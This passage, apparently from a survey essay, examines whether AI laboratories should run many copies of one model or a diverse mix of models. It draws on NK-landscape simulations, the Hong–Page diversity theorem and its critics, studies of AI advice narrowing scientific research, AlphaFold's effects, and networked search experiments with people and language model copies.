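When everyone could see and reach the whole landscape, the mixture remained the best arrangement but progress slowed. Thoma thinks it slowed because the extractors all went to the higher hill as soon as somebody found it, and neglected the lower one. AI copies that read a common forum come closer to this situation than human scientists do. A laboratory could restore a medium range by showing each copy only the work near its own topic.

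Results from a single landscape can't establish how much scientists should learn from one another. Alexander and colleagues also ran an NK simulation in which everyone adopted any single change that had improved one agent's score. With random tables, this sharing made almost no difference. For example, with 96 choices that each depended on four others, the average final score was 0.72 with sharing and 0.70 without. When they instead used tables in which a choice scored higher the more its surrounding choices agreed with it, sharing cut the average search from 998 steps to 278.

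The random tables gave a poor result because a change that works for one agent may not work for another whose other choices differ. Lazer and Friedman's agents avoid this problem by copying whole solutions. Alexander and colleagues conclude that the value of learning from others depends on the shape of the landscape, which researchers generally don't know. This is a fair objection to any general recommendation, including Wu's, although a laboratory can often tell whether its choices interact strongly.

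### Diversity against ability

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, ask who should be in the group in the first place. They found that a team drawn at random from a large pool of capable agents can beat a team of the individually best agents. They support this with a simulation and with a theorem. Once an ambiguity about ties is removed, the theorem rests on these premises:

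1. All agents agree on how good each solution is, and none ever moves to a worse one.
2. No agent reaches the best solution from every starting point.
3. For every solution except the best, some type of agent in the pool can improve it.
4. One type of agent is better on average than every other type.

The members of a team take turns, each starting from where the previous one stopped, until nobody can improve the solution. If the pool is so large that it contains many agents of every type, the ten best agents are all of the same type. They get stuck at the same solutions, so nine of them add nothing to the first. A large enough random team contains every type. By premise 3, some member can improve any solution except the best, so the team always reaches the best one.

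The mathematician Abigail Thompson thinks this result proves very little. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, she calls the arguments fundamentally flawed and presents them as a misuse of mathematics. The published theorem fails when several solutions are equally good, because agents can then move between them without making progress. This is easy to fix, but the corrected theorem is close to trivial. Premise 3 already guarantees that a team with every type of agent will succeed, premise 2 guarantees that one type alone will sometimes fail, and the "team of the best" is one type repeated. She also objects to treating quantities in such a model as human qualities, at a time when diversity was affecting university admissions and hiring.

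Her criticism is convincing for people, since no university chooses between a varied department and ten clones of its best professor. But an AI laboratory faces almost exactly that choice, so the same feature that makes the theorem uninteresting for hiring people makes it relevant to AI copies. Page said in the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* (2004) that the best problem solvers may be ineffective as a group if they think about a problem similarly.

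The simulation is less extreme than the theorem because its best agents are similar but not identical. Random teams still beat teams of the best agents, by roughly two points out of a hundred. But the heights on its landscapes were random, so an agent that did well on one landscape was mostly lucky and would not necessarily do well on the next. Other modelers found that teams of the best agents did better on smoother landscapes, where ability carries over, though a larger pool of search methods could restore diversity's advantage. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated Hong and Page's models and judged them inadequate for studying the trade-off between diversity and ability. They say that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models don't provide reliable evidence of when.

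### Copies of the strongest model, or a mixture?

Premise 3 matters most for this choice. A team gets stuck only at a solution that no member can improve, so its risk of getting stuck depends on how much the members' blind spots overlap.

Suppose a problem has 100 inferior solutions where a model could get stuck. The strongest available model gets stuck at 20 of them, and each of several weaker models gets stuck at 50. The table shows the average number at which every model on the team would get stuck, under two assumptions. In the first, where one model gets stuck is unrelated to where the others do. In the second, each weaker model gets stuck at the same 20 as the strongest model and at 30 others chosen at random.

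| Team | Unrelated blind spots | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of copies of the strongest model | 20 | 20 |
| Two different weaker models | 25 | 31 |
| Three different weaker models | 12.5 | 24 |
| The strongest model and two weaker ones | 5 | 20 |

Three weaker models outperform a thousand copies of the strongest if their blind spots are unrelated, but if they are shared, no number of weaker models can match it. Models that learned from much the same text probably fall somewhere between these cases, and the theorem doesn't determine where. To find out, a laboratory would have to test its candidates on old problems and count how often they fail on the same ones.

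In both columns, the strongest model with two weaker partners does at least as well as any other team. So the argument supports adding different models to the strongest one more than replacing it. But the weaker models use computing power that could run more copies of the strongest model, and more copies finish sooner when the work divides into separate tasks.

The calculation also assumes (premise 1) that everyone can tell which of two solutions is better. A weaker model may mistake a worse solution for an improvement and pass it on. This risk is small when a program can score the result but much greater in open-ended research. There, a mixed team may need its strongest model to judge proposals, which would reintroduce that model's blind spots.

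Copies with different instructions can also count as different types in the theorem, but only if one can improve a solution where another is stuck.

### The argument that the future of AI is many

The philosophers Daniel Singer and Luca Garzino Demo apply this literature to AI in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026). They argue that companies build, test and plan for single, ever more capable models, but that deep discoveries are more likely to come from diverse groups of agents. They expect such groups to search more widely, keep alternatives open for longer, and leave some members free to speculate while others check the evidence. AI agents should also avoid much of the friction that makes diverse human teams hard to run.

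They list three ways to make agents differ. A developer can increase the randomness of the agents' output, instruct them to reason from different perspectives (such as those of an economist and a political theorist), or build them from models with different training data or architectures. They think telling one model to criticize its own work is not enough, because its criticism comes from the same training as its mistakes. They also want some groups to work separately, so that a cautious manager can't suppress a risky idea before anyone has developed it.

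The argument relies on most of the models in this field. To support wider search, Singer and Garzino Demo cite Kitcher, Weisberg and Muldoon, and above all Hong and Page, whose theorem they describe as a deeper and mathematically grounded result. To support preserving alternatives, they cite Zollman, as well as Lazer and Friedman, and use peptic ulcers as the historical case. Several of these sources give the argument less support than it needs. The benefit of mixing mavericks and followers largely disappeared once the programming errors were corrected, and the Zollman effect occurs only on hard problems with little data. Palmer's study can't have ended a line of research that hardly anyone was pursuing.

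Lazer and Friedman's result is better supported, and Wu reproduced its main pattern. But the agents in both simulations follow identical rules and differ only in where they start and what they have found. The simulations therefore support giving copies of one AI model different starting points and letting them work separately for a while, but they provide no reason to build agents from different models.

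For that, Singer and Garzino Demo depend mainly on Hong and Page, and therefore on premise 3. The Parkinson's example shows what this premise requires. A hundred different models that all began with the old design and changed one thing at a time would be as stuck as a hundred copies of one model. A model with different training would help if it were inclined to change the cells, the dye and the length of the experiment together. So would a copy of the original model instructed to start with that combination, if somebody had thought of it.

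## Scientists who all consult the same AI

Many human scientists now take advice from AI systems, and large numbers of them consult the same few. They are less alike than copies of one model, because they share only the adviser and each has their own training and opinions. But they are the closest comparison to AI researchers with both a simulation and field data. The field data come from millions of published papers, which record the scientists' choices.

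The worry that shared tools will narrow research is older than AI agents. An influential paper, *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024), compares science to farming, where planting a single crop (a monoculture) is efficient but lets one pest destroy the whole harvest. In a monoculture of knowing, researchers favor the questions and methods that AI handles well and neglect the rest. In a monoculture of knowers, they treat the AI as a neutral observer and lose the viewpoints that people from different backgrounds would have brought.

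This can happen without anyone intending it. When online studies became popular in the social sciences, questionnaires became more common than measurements of behavior because they are easy to put online. AI tools can also spread choices that their users never see. Building a tool requires dozens or even hundreds of judgements about data and training, and a team that can't afford to build its own inherits all of those judgements from the tool it adopts.

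Messeri and Crockett think scientists may fail to notice the narrowing. They call this an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis but are exploring only those that AI can test. Suppose AI is good at predicting which molecules break up protein clumps and poor at modeling the immune system. Parkinson's researchers could then test a hundred thousand molecules a year and feel that they had never searched so widely, while hardly anyone studied the immune explanation.

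Their article is an argument about what could go wrong and doesn't measure how often it does. They say some uses of AI carry these risks and others may not, but they leave open when consulting the same AI does harm.

### A simulation of shared advice

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, by Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, studies that question with an NK model, where a research strategy is a string of yes-or-no choices whose values depend on one another. A hundred teams start with random strategies of 20 choices each. The AI can help with ten of the choices, such as how to analyze data, but not with the other ten, such as which animals to test a drug on. Each team has the expertise to change only some of the 20 choices by itself.

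In every round, a team does one of three things:

- It copies the whole strategy of its most successful neighbor, with a probability of 10 or 20 percent.
- It asks the AI about the ten choices that the AI can help with.
- It explores, by changing one random choice within its own expertise.

A team keeps a change only if its score rises, but trying the change uses up the round either way. The rate of AI use is the share of non-copying rounds that teams spend asking the AI, which ranges from 12.5 to 87.5 percent.

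The simplest AI recommends that every team use the ten computational choices of the highest-scoring team in the community. It adds no ideas or biases of its own and only passes on what a team has already found. This part of the simulation therefore tests the effect of shared results, whereas Messeri and Crockett worry largely about biases built into a tool, which act like shared priors.

The effect of the advice depends on how cleanly the problem separates into the AI's half and the other half. Fazelpour and colleagues measure this with

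ρ = dependencies within the same half / all dependencies

In the main runs, the value of each choice depends on ten settings, its own and nine others. If ρ is 1, all ten are in the same half, so a team can settle the computational choices without thinking about the rest. If ρ is 0.6, about four of the ten are in the other half.

When ρ was 0.8 or higher, communities that asked the AI at low to moderate rates ended with better average scores than communities without it. When ρ was 0.7 or lower, the AI made little difference at best, and heavy use made the final scores worse. Uniform advice reduced variety, measured as the number of choices that differ between two teams, added up over the whole run. Variety fell in every setting, by 25 percent on average. The loss was larger on separable problems, where the advice helped most, so a loss of variety does not always indicate a problem.

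To see why separability matters, suppose the leading Parkinson's team studies human cells with an image-analysis program, and the AI recommends the program to everyone. If the program works equally well on mouse cells, every team gains at once. If it works only on human cells, the teams with mouse cells try it, get worse results and go back to their old program, having wasted a round.

Asking the AI can waste many rounds that a team could have spent exploring. If a team copies in 10 percent of its rounds and uses the AI in 75 percent of the rest, it asks the AI in 67.5 percent of all rounds and explores in 22.5 percent. Without the AI, it would explore in 90 percent. Because the AI can recommend only what some team has found, it also has fewer good results to recommend when the community explores a quarter as much.

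On separable problems the advice works, so the teams adopt the leader's computational choices early and stop looking for better ones, much as Lazer and Friedman's well-connected agents did. This is why heavy use reduced the benefit even when ρ was 1.

Uniform advice helped teams with little expertise most. On fully separable problems, it raised scores by more than 20 percent in the first tenth of the run, whether teams could change five or fifteen choices themselves. By the end, communities of teams that could change five often still had a small advantage over similar communities without AI. Those that could change fifteen frequently ended up worse off, because they would have explored the possible solutions well without AI.

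### Varying the advice

Fazelpour and colleagues then tried two remedies. A randomized AI recommends the computational choices of a team picked at random from the top tenth, instead of always recommending those of the leading team. A personalized AI analyzes everything a team is doing and identifies the one computational choice that, if changed, would most improve the team's score.

| Advice | Fully separable problem | Problem with ρ of 0.7 or less | Variety during the search |
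|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Helps at low to moderate use | No help, and harm at high use | Falls |
| Randomized | Helps even at high use | No help, and harm at high use | Falls |
| Personalized | Helps slightly less than randomized | Helps | Holds steady or rises a little at low use |

Randomizing the AI's advice can't fix its failure to consider a team's circumstances. The team with mouse cells now hears about one of ten programs, but most of the ten may still be made for human cells. Personalized advice avoids this problem, and it also sends teams in different directions because their circumstances differ.

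The AI does less well on fully separable problems because it recommends one improvement at a time, which takes a team to the nearest peak. Teams also spend rounds on the computational half when the other half needs just as much work. Scores rose markedly when teams shifted their expertise toward the choices the AI couldn't help with. They also rose when the AI could recommend two changes at once, though two would not have been enough for the laboratory that had to change its cells, dye and experiment length together.

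*Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, a 2025 conference paper by O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, reports weaker support for personalization in another version of the model. In this version, the AI handled only four of the 20 choices and checked every combination to find the best one for the team. When asking the AI replaced exploring, communities with a personalized AI did best if teams asked at a rate of 25 percent. At 75 percent, they ended up doing worse than communities with no AI. A mixed community, in which only half the teams had the AI, came close to the best result at 25 percent and beat all the others at 75 percent. Its teams with AI made fast early gains that spread to everyone, while its other teams kept exploring.

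Heavy use did harm because the advice soon stopped being useful. Four yes-or-no choices have only 16 combinations, so a team that already has the best one learns nothing by asking again until it changes something else. The simulated teams kept asking at a fixed rate, which seems to explain part of the harm, since real scientists would probably notice and stop. On a more rugged landscape, where the advice stayed useful for longer, frequent use of the personalized AI helped.

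Both versions idealize the AI. Teams see at once whether advice is good, whereas a real team may need years to discover that a method misled it. The personalized AI can also predict the exact effect of changes that nobody has tried. Fazelpour and colleagues tested one that sometimes made mistakes, and it did only slightly worse, but its errors were random. Neither version includes an adviser with systematic errors, which would mislead every team in the same way.

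### What 41 million papers show

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for a narrowing of focus in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published from 1980 to 2025. To find the papers that used AI, they trained BERT, a small language model, on titles and abstracts from AI journals and conferences, then had it classify the rest. Its F1 score against expert labels was 0.875. This score combines the share of AI papers it found with the share of its picks that were right, and 1 is perfect. BERT identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75 percent of the total.

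Using AI was associated with a better career. Scientists who used it published 3.02 times more papers a year and received 4.84 times more citations, and junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Individual scientists have good reasons to use AI even if it narrows science.

To measure breadth, the researchers used another language model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects are close together. They then sampled papers and measured the diameter of the region each sample covered. The diameter was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers than for other papers. The gap appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 percent of the 200-plus subfields.

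Hao and colleagues also counted how often papers that cite the same earlier work cite one another. When the earlier work used AI, this happened 22 percent less often. They describe the result as "lonely crowds", many people working on the same popular topic without engaging with each other. A topic's popularity and funding were almost unrelated to how much AI its researchers used. The amount of available data was related, so AI research seems to gather where data are plentiful.

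The 4.63 percent is a difference between AI papers and other papers, not a measure of how much science as a whole narrowed. AI papers are less than 1 percent of the total, so they could all be about one protein without much changing the range of everything else. To show that AI narrowed science, one would need to know what the same scientists would have studied without it. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

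The method could produce a gap for two reasons even if AI changed nobody's choice of topic. First, AI suits some topics better than others, so its users will cluster in those topics, just as telescope users cluster in astronomy. Second, BERT selects papers by terms like "neural network" in their titles and abstracts, and the measure of breadth also depends on the content of the text, so papers that share a technical vocabulary will probably seem closer together than their subjects are. BERT also misses scientists who use AI without mentioning it in the title or abstract.

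The results on citations have an innocent explanation too. The papers that cite an AI paper cover 3.46 percent more ground than the papers that cite other work. If an AI paper offers a tool that a geneticist and a cancer surgeon can both use, they will both cite it and have no reason to cite each other. Hao and colleagues also found that some papers that don't cite each other are extremely close in subject, which suggests duplicated work. But their sample had about ten times as many pairs that don't cite each other as pairs that do, and the closest pair in a larger group tends to be closer by chance.

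Other studies partly confirm the clustering. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) counted topics instead of measuring distances between texts. In most fields, the five most popular topics' share of AI papers was about 20 percentage points higher than their share of other papers. Papers that reported other methods were no more concentrated than papers that reported none, so sharing a method doesn't by itself explain the result. The explanation could still be that AI suits some topics better than others.

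Scientists who work on popular topics can still have unusual ideas. In a sample of 1.1 million publications, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that almost 22 percent of AI papers ranked in the top tenth for new combinations of existing knowledge, compared with under 10 percent of other papers. Non-AI papers were slightly more likely to introduce a new phrase.

### Have chatbots changed anything yet?

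Most of the AI in the 41 million papers is older than ChatGPT. The common methods include support vector machines and principal component analysis, statistical techniques that researchers use to sort or simplify data, not to get advice on what to study. The political scientist Henry Farrell makes a similar point in *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, but he expects language models to make matters worse. He argues that scientists already copy whatever kind of paper gets through peer review, and that language models are very good at reproducing a genre.

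If he is right, papers should have become more alike since late 2022. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025 and found little sign of this. The average difference between two papers barely changed in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but that decline began well before 2022, as the field converged on deep learning, and has slowed slightly since 2021.

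Papers in health and life sciences, the apparent exception, became more alike much faster after 2022, mostly because of standard passages about licensing, open access and author contributions. Removing 105 such phrases eliminated most of the apparent decline in diversity. Anyone who measures diversity by comparing texts could mistake such passages for a real decline.

This is decent evidence against a large change by 2025, but a small one could easily have gone undetected. Two randomly chosen papers have almost nothing in common. If 5 percent of a field moved to a single new topic, only 0.25 percent of random pairs would have both papers on that topic, so the average would hardly change. Papers from 2025 also often report projects that scientists chose a year or more earlier, when AI gave much weaker advice.

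### AlphaFold and the choice of proteins

The best evidence that AI can widen research comes from AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Biologists have had free access to its predictions since 2021, and the database now covers more than 200 million proteins. Experimenters had solved only about 130,000 structures in five decades. Because AlphaFold 2 learned from those structures, it might have been expected to keep biologists on familiar proteins.

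In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) compared proteins that already had an experimental structure, for which AlphaFold's predictions added little, with proteins that had none. After AlphaFold's release, basic research on proteins without an experimental structure rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to those with one. They saw no such shift in early drug development, perhaps because more basic research has to come first.

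Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found a similar change among papers that use protein structures. By 2025, the share of these papers on genes without an experimental structure was 5.6 percentage points above its earlier trend. Work on previously neglected human genes also increased.

The evidence is more divided on which structures experimenters choose to solve. Sun and colleagues found that the share of new structures that were of novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but stopped falling after AlphaFold came out. In *AI in Science*, a study that Google DeepMind helped to fund, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45 to 49 percent more structures, and that these were more distinctive. They can't rule out a "streetlight effect", where scientists crowd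 onto problems that suit AI.

Mohnen and Gans (2026) studied 530,495 proteins in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared proteins that AlphaFold predicts confidently with those it predicts less well. Where the predictions were good, experimenters deposited 64 percent more follow-up structures of already solved proteins, such as the protein bound to a drug. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and those that appeared were mostly of close relatives of solved proteins. Structures from new protein families became less common.

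The studies disagree partly because they use different comparisons. Sun and colleagues compare the field with where its own past trend was heading, while Mohnen and Gans compare well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones. A halt in a decline can look like an expansion in the first comparison and like no change in the second. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since Sun and colleagues also found that the halt was concentrated among well-predicted proteins. For now, there seems to be good evidence that biology that uses structures has widened, but not that experimental work on structures has.

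The narrowing that Mohnen and Gans describe could also reinforce itself. Results from today's experiments become training data for the next AI system, so if experimenters neglect remote protein families, that system will have little data on them. No individual laboratory has much reason to prevent this, because it would pay for the difficult experiment while everyone shared the benefit.

### When a tool widens a field

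Sun and colleagues offer a simple model of why one tool widens research and another narrows it. Let z be how far a project is from existing knowledge. The tool's contribution to that project is the ratio

r(z) = chance of success with the tool / chance of success without it

If r rises with z, the tool helps most with unfamiliar projects and draws researchers toward them. If r falls with z, the tool draws researchers toward what they already know.

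Suppose a familiar project succeeds 60 percent of the time and an unfamiliar one 5 percent of the time, but the unfamiliar one is worth six times as much. The expected values are 0.60 and 0.30, so a researcher picks the familiar project. A tool that raises the chances to 66 and 15 percent changes the expected values to 0.66 and 0.90, and she switches. If the tool instead raises the chances to 90 and 6 percent, the expected values are 0.90 and 0.36, and she has more reason than before to stay with the familiar project.

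Sun and colleagues argue that AlphaFold is the first sort of tool, because it learned general rules about how proteins fold. An older technique called molecular replacement is the second sort, because it works only if someone has already solved the structure of a similar protein. AlphaFold also resembles the personalized adviser in the simulation, since it gives a different answer for each protein and doesn't steer everyone toward studying the same protein.

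### From advised scientists to copies

Personalized advice, like a sparse network, preserves differences but doesn't create them. It keeps the simulated teams varied only because they already differ before they ask for advice. Teams with the same strategy would get the same recommendation, so a hundred copies that start from one design would all get identical advice, however carefully the adviser tailored it.

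The results for uniform advice are more relevant if a laboratory has already started its copies in different directions. A forum where every copy can read about the current leader's methods works much like the uniform AI. Copies also resemble the teams with broad expertise, which benefited least from such advice and often did worse with it. The laboratory could limit how often copies read the forum, or let half of them work without it, as in the mixed community in the 2025 model.

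Scientists can also reject the AI's advice for reasons it doesn't share. A biologist who has spent years working with mouse cells may know why a recommended research program will fail on them. Copies of the AI that check one another's proposals are more likely to share a mistake.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) puts this into a model in which more use of AI produces more studies but also makes their errors more alike. The best arrangement in the model is a mixture of human and AI research. That conclusion depends on harms that the model assumes, but standard statistics shows how costly similar errors can be. If the errors of n studies have a correlation of c with one another, together they are worth only

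n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent studies. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred studies are worth 4.8 independent ones, and a thousand are worth 4.98. For copies, the size of c matters far more than the number of studies, and it will depend on the question and on how much their methods differ.

Copies, like scientists, will probably be drawn to questions with plentiful data. Scientists may choose these questions partly because AI papers help their careers. Copies have no careers, but many can analyze a dataset and can't collect a new one, so they will tend to work where data already exist. A developer who rewards them for the number of results they finish would strengthen that tendency.

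Better models could widen or narrow the search, depending on where they improve most. A laboratory could estimate this by testing an old and a new model on the same past research problems, some from crowded fields and some from neglected ones, and comparing how much the success rate rises in each group. If it rises mainly in the crowded fields, copies that choose their own projects will have more reason to work there after each upgrade.

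## Experiments in which networked groups search for a hidden optimum

In Lazer and Friedman's simulations, agents copied the best solution they could see, so well-connected groups settled on a solution too early. People may copy differently, so experimenters have given similar search problems to networked groups of people. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, July 2026) repeated the best known of these experiments with language model agents. Each group consisted of sixteen copies of one model, so the results give some idea of how much worse copies search because they start out alike, and how much worse because they see one another's results.

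### Looking for oil in a desert

In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) had groups of sixteen people play an online game called Wildcat Wells. Players had fifteen rounds to search a desert map for oil, choosing one spot per round. The map had one main peak, where the payoff was highest, among lower and irregular ground. After each round, players saw where their three network neighbors had drilled so far and the payoff from each spot.

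In all eight networks, every player had three neighbors. The networks differed in average path length, the average number of steps between two players, which ranged from 2.2 to 3.9. Players saw only their neighbors' choices, so those further away learned of a good spot only when somebody copied it.

*Long-Run Learning in Games of Cooperation* (Mason, Suri and Watts, 2014) reports that the experiment had 29 sessions. In each session, a group played once in every network, for a total of 232 games. In another 24 games, sixteen people searched the map without seeing one another's results.

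Groups that shared results did better on average than groups that did not, and groups whose networks had short paths did better than groups whose networks had long ones. Lazer and Friedman's simulation had predicted the opposite for hard problems, and the map had the features that were supposed to favor networks with long paths.

He and colleagues reanalyzed the human data and found that each extra step of average path length was associated with 4.65 fewer points, a difference of almost 8 points between the networks with the shortest and longest average paths. The effect is statistically clear if every game counts separately (p = 0.010), but less certain with one average for each of the only eight networks (p = 0.082). The experiment is therefore better evidence that short paths did no harm than that they helped.

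Mason and Watts's experiment also has little bearing on very dense communication. It compared different arrangements of the same number of links. Each player had three neighbors and so saw a fifth of the other players, far fewer than in the complete networks of the earlier simulations.

### How people copied

In He and colleagues' summary of the original explanation, people copied partially and noisily, which kept their choices varied enough for fast-spreading information to remain useful. The human data fit this explanation. From the second round on, people chose a spot close to one of their neighbors' previous choices only 54 percent of the time. The average distance between two players fell from 43 grid cells to 10 over the game, so the groups converged only partly.

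Exploring helped the group, while copying raised the copier's own score, so everyone had a reason to leave exploring to others. People still explored a lot in early rounds and copied mostly in later ones. Mason and colleagues found that experienced players explored slightly more at the start and switched to copying more abruptly near the end. They think this suggests the early exploration was strategic rather than generous, though they warn that they did not design the experiment to study experience.

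*Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) used a simulation to show how the findings of Lazer and Friedman and those of Mason and Watts could both be right. The simulation put 100 agents on NK landscapes with 15 yes-or-no choices and connected them in one of ten networks, which included a complete network and larger versions of Mason and Watts's eight. In every step, each agent looked at a few of its contacts, usually three, and considered either the best or the most common of their solutions, depending on the rule being tested. It adopted that solution if it scored higher than its own, and otherwise tried changing one of its own choices.

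On landscapes with many peaks, agents that copied the best solution ended up with better solutions in networks with long paths between agents than in networks with short ones. The reverse was true of agents that copied the most common solution, and they beat the other agents in every network. The pattern was the same on a landscape like the desert map.

Copying the most common solution works well because agents copy little at first. Each agent starts with a random solution out of 32,768, so an agent's three contacts almost always have three different solutions at the start. Since none is more common than the others, the agent searches on its own. A solution spreads widely only after several agents have reached it, and by then the group has looked at many others.

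The players in the desert seem to have done something similar, since they were disproportionately likely to copy a spot if at least two of their three neighbors had chosen it. However, Barkoczi and Galesic say they don't know exactly which strategies people used, so this reconciliation is plausible but unconfirmed.

The rule might work less well for copies of one AI model. It relies on agreement building gradually among agents that start with different solutions, and copies with the same first idea agree immediately. An agent in the simulation can still check the score of a popular solution before adopting it, but in research without a score, a copy that followed the majority might just be following its own first guess.

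People can also behave like Lazer and Friedman's agents if the task encourages it. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) had 180 people with statistical training build predictive models, mostly in groups of ten. Each of the eight trials compared a fully connected group with one in which each person saw four neighbors. Participants could add or remove one variable at a time or copy someone else's whole model. A leaderboard showed them the best scores, and the software undid any change that made a model worse.

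The fully connected groups were ahead after the first round, but the sparse group found the better model in all eight trials. In four trials it found the best possible model, which no fully connected group did. Both kinds of group explored equally often, but people in the sparse groups were more spread out across the possible models, so the same amount of exploring covered more of them.

This is the clearest evidence from human subjects that dense communication can end a search too early. The setup differs from the desert game in several ways, including the number of links, the ruggedness of the problem and the pressure to copy the leader, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the result.

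### Taking breaks from each other

A group can also limit communication by sharing everything, but less often. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, tested this with groups of three. Each person had 17 attempts to find the shortest round trip through 25 cities on a map. In some groups, members saw one another's routes after every attempt, in others after every third attempt, and in the rest never.

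| Contact | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group | Average quality of routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | High |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | High |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | Lower |

Groups with breaks found the best route about as often as isolated people did, and their average routes were as good as those of people in constant contact. The difference between 48.3 and 44.1 percent could easily be chance. The difference between 48.3 and 33.3 percent was statistically significant after adjustment for map difficulty and player ability.

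People in constant contact often came close to the answer without reaching it. They had 22 or 23 of the 25 legs right in 18.5 percent of their rounds, compared with 10.6 percent for people who had breaks. But from that position they improved their route only 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent for people who had breaks. After a break, even the person with the best route in a group gained from seeing the others' routes, because those worse routes included correct legs that the best one lacked.

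In a second set of trials, people could reload their own best route with one click. They then tried far fewer routes, and the advantage of breaks disappeared. All three kinds of group found the shortest route 38 to 39 percent of the time. AI agents also usually save their best version and continue from it. If each copy keeps returning to its own best result, keeping the copies apart may not produce much variety.

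### The desert game with copies of one model

He and colleagues kept the sixteen players, fifteen rounds and eight networks, but replaced the people with copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025. They made 60 new maps, each a grid of 101 by 101 cells with a single highest peak worth 100 points. A third of the maps had no other major peaks, a third had three and a third had eight. These other peaks were worth 70 to 85 points each. Every group type played every map in every network, for a total of 480 games per condition.

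In each round, every copy received a fresh prompt with the rules, its own past choices and payoffs, and those of its three neighbors. According to the prompt, the copy was one agent in a network, and its only objective was to maximize its own total payoff. The prompt contained no advice about where to begin.

In 7,677 of 7,680 cases, the copies began at the exact center of the grid. They had not yet seen any results, so this crowding must come from their shared priors and identical prompts.

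A group has trouble spreading out after such a start. In the second round, each copy's prompt listed the same cell with the same payoff four times, once for itself and once for each neighbor. The sixteen prompts differed only in the numbers that identified the agents, so only those numbers and random sampling could lead the copies to choose differently.

In a second condition, He and colleagues added one sentence to the first prompt, asking the copy to choose its first cell uniformly at random. This simple form of seeding was the only change, and it raised the average payoff over the whole game by 9.44 points. Starting in the same cell wastes only 15 of a group's 240 choices, since the sixteen copies learn in one round what one could have learned alone. But the groups that began at the center were still 6.53 points behind in the final round.

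The network mattered much less. The difference between networks with the shortest and longest paths was under 3 points for every kind of agent. With a random start, copies earned 1.37 points more for each one-step reduction in average path length. With the default start, the network made no clear difference. By the final round, it made no clear difference with either start.

He and colleagues also wrote two conventional search programs for comparison. These Bayesian agents begin at random places. After each round, an agent fits a smooth surface to all the payoffs it has seen, which gives every cell x an estimated payoff μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). One version then picks the cell with the highest value of

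μ(x) + κ·σ(x)

where κ sets how much the agent favors unfamiliar cells. If κ is 2, an unfamiliar cell with an estimate of 60 and an uncertainty of 15 scores 90. A familiar cell with an estimate of 80 and an uncertainty of 2 scores only 84, so the agent tries the unfamiliar one. The other version picks the cell with the largest expected improvement on the best payoff so far.

| | Copies, default start | Copies, random start | Bayesian agents | People |
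|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff in the final round | 84–91 | 93–97 | 97–100 | not comparable |
| Games in which the group found the peak | 25–54% | 62–76% | 91–99% | not comparable |
| Choices close to a neighbor's previous one | 77% | 86% | 74–75% | 54% |
| Average distance between players at the end | 2–3 cells | 2–3 cells | 2–3 cells | 10 cells |

The ranges for payoffs and peaks cover the three levels of difficulty. Finding the peak means reaching at least 99 points. People's payoffs are not comparable because they played on different maps. As a lower bound, groups that chose at random in every round found the peak in 11 percent of games.

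Tight agreement is a problem only if a group reaches it before finding the peak. The copies gathered much more tightly than people did, but so did the Bayesian agents, which nearly always found the peak. All sixteen Bayesian agents in a group also follow the same rule, but they do well because they start in different places and the rule sends them to unfamiliar cells before they gather. By round 5, their groups had found the peak more often than groups of randomly started copies had by round 15.

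He and colleagues suspect that the copies followed their neighbors' positions while paying little attention to payoffs. The correlation between how often an agent copied and how much it earned was 0.25 for the default copies and 0.42 with a random start, compared with 0.69 for people and about 0.9 for the Bayesian agents. But the measure treats any choice within three cells of a neighbor's previous choice as copying, so agents that all stay on the peak count as copying one another. A group that finds the peak early will therefore have both a high copying rate and high earnings, which probably explains much of the Bayesian agents' high correlation.

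### Which cause cost more

In this game, starting alike reduced the copies' earnings more than sharing results did. One sentence about the first choice raised earnings by more than three times the effect of the network. Faster communication either helped or had no effect. The copies with a random start earned more even though they copied more.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because He and colleagues varied the starting points from almost complete agreement to random choice but varied communication only among networks in which each copy had three neighbors. They did not test copies with no contact or copies that could all see one another, so sharing results may do harm that the experiment could not detect. Even with a random start, 24 to 38 percent of the groups never found the peak, although their members typically ended up close together. That looks like premature consensus, which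 could have arisen because the copies followed their neighbors too readily or because they explore too little with or without neighbors.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) provides some evidence for the second explanation. In its experiment, language model agents chose one of two peers to delegate to in each of 50 rounds. The agents had no group to follow, yet they committed to one peer within the first few rounds and often stuck with the worse one for the rest of the run.

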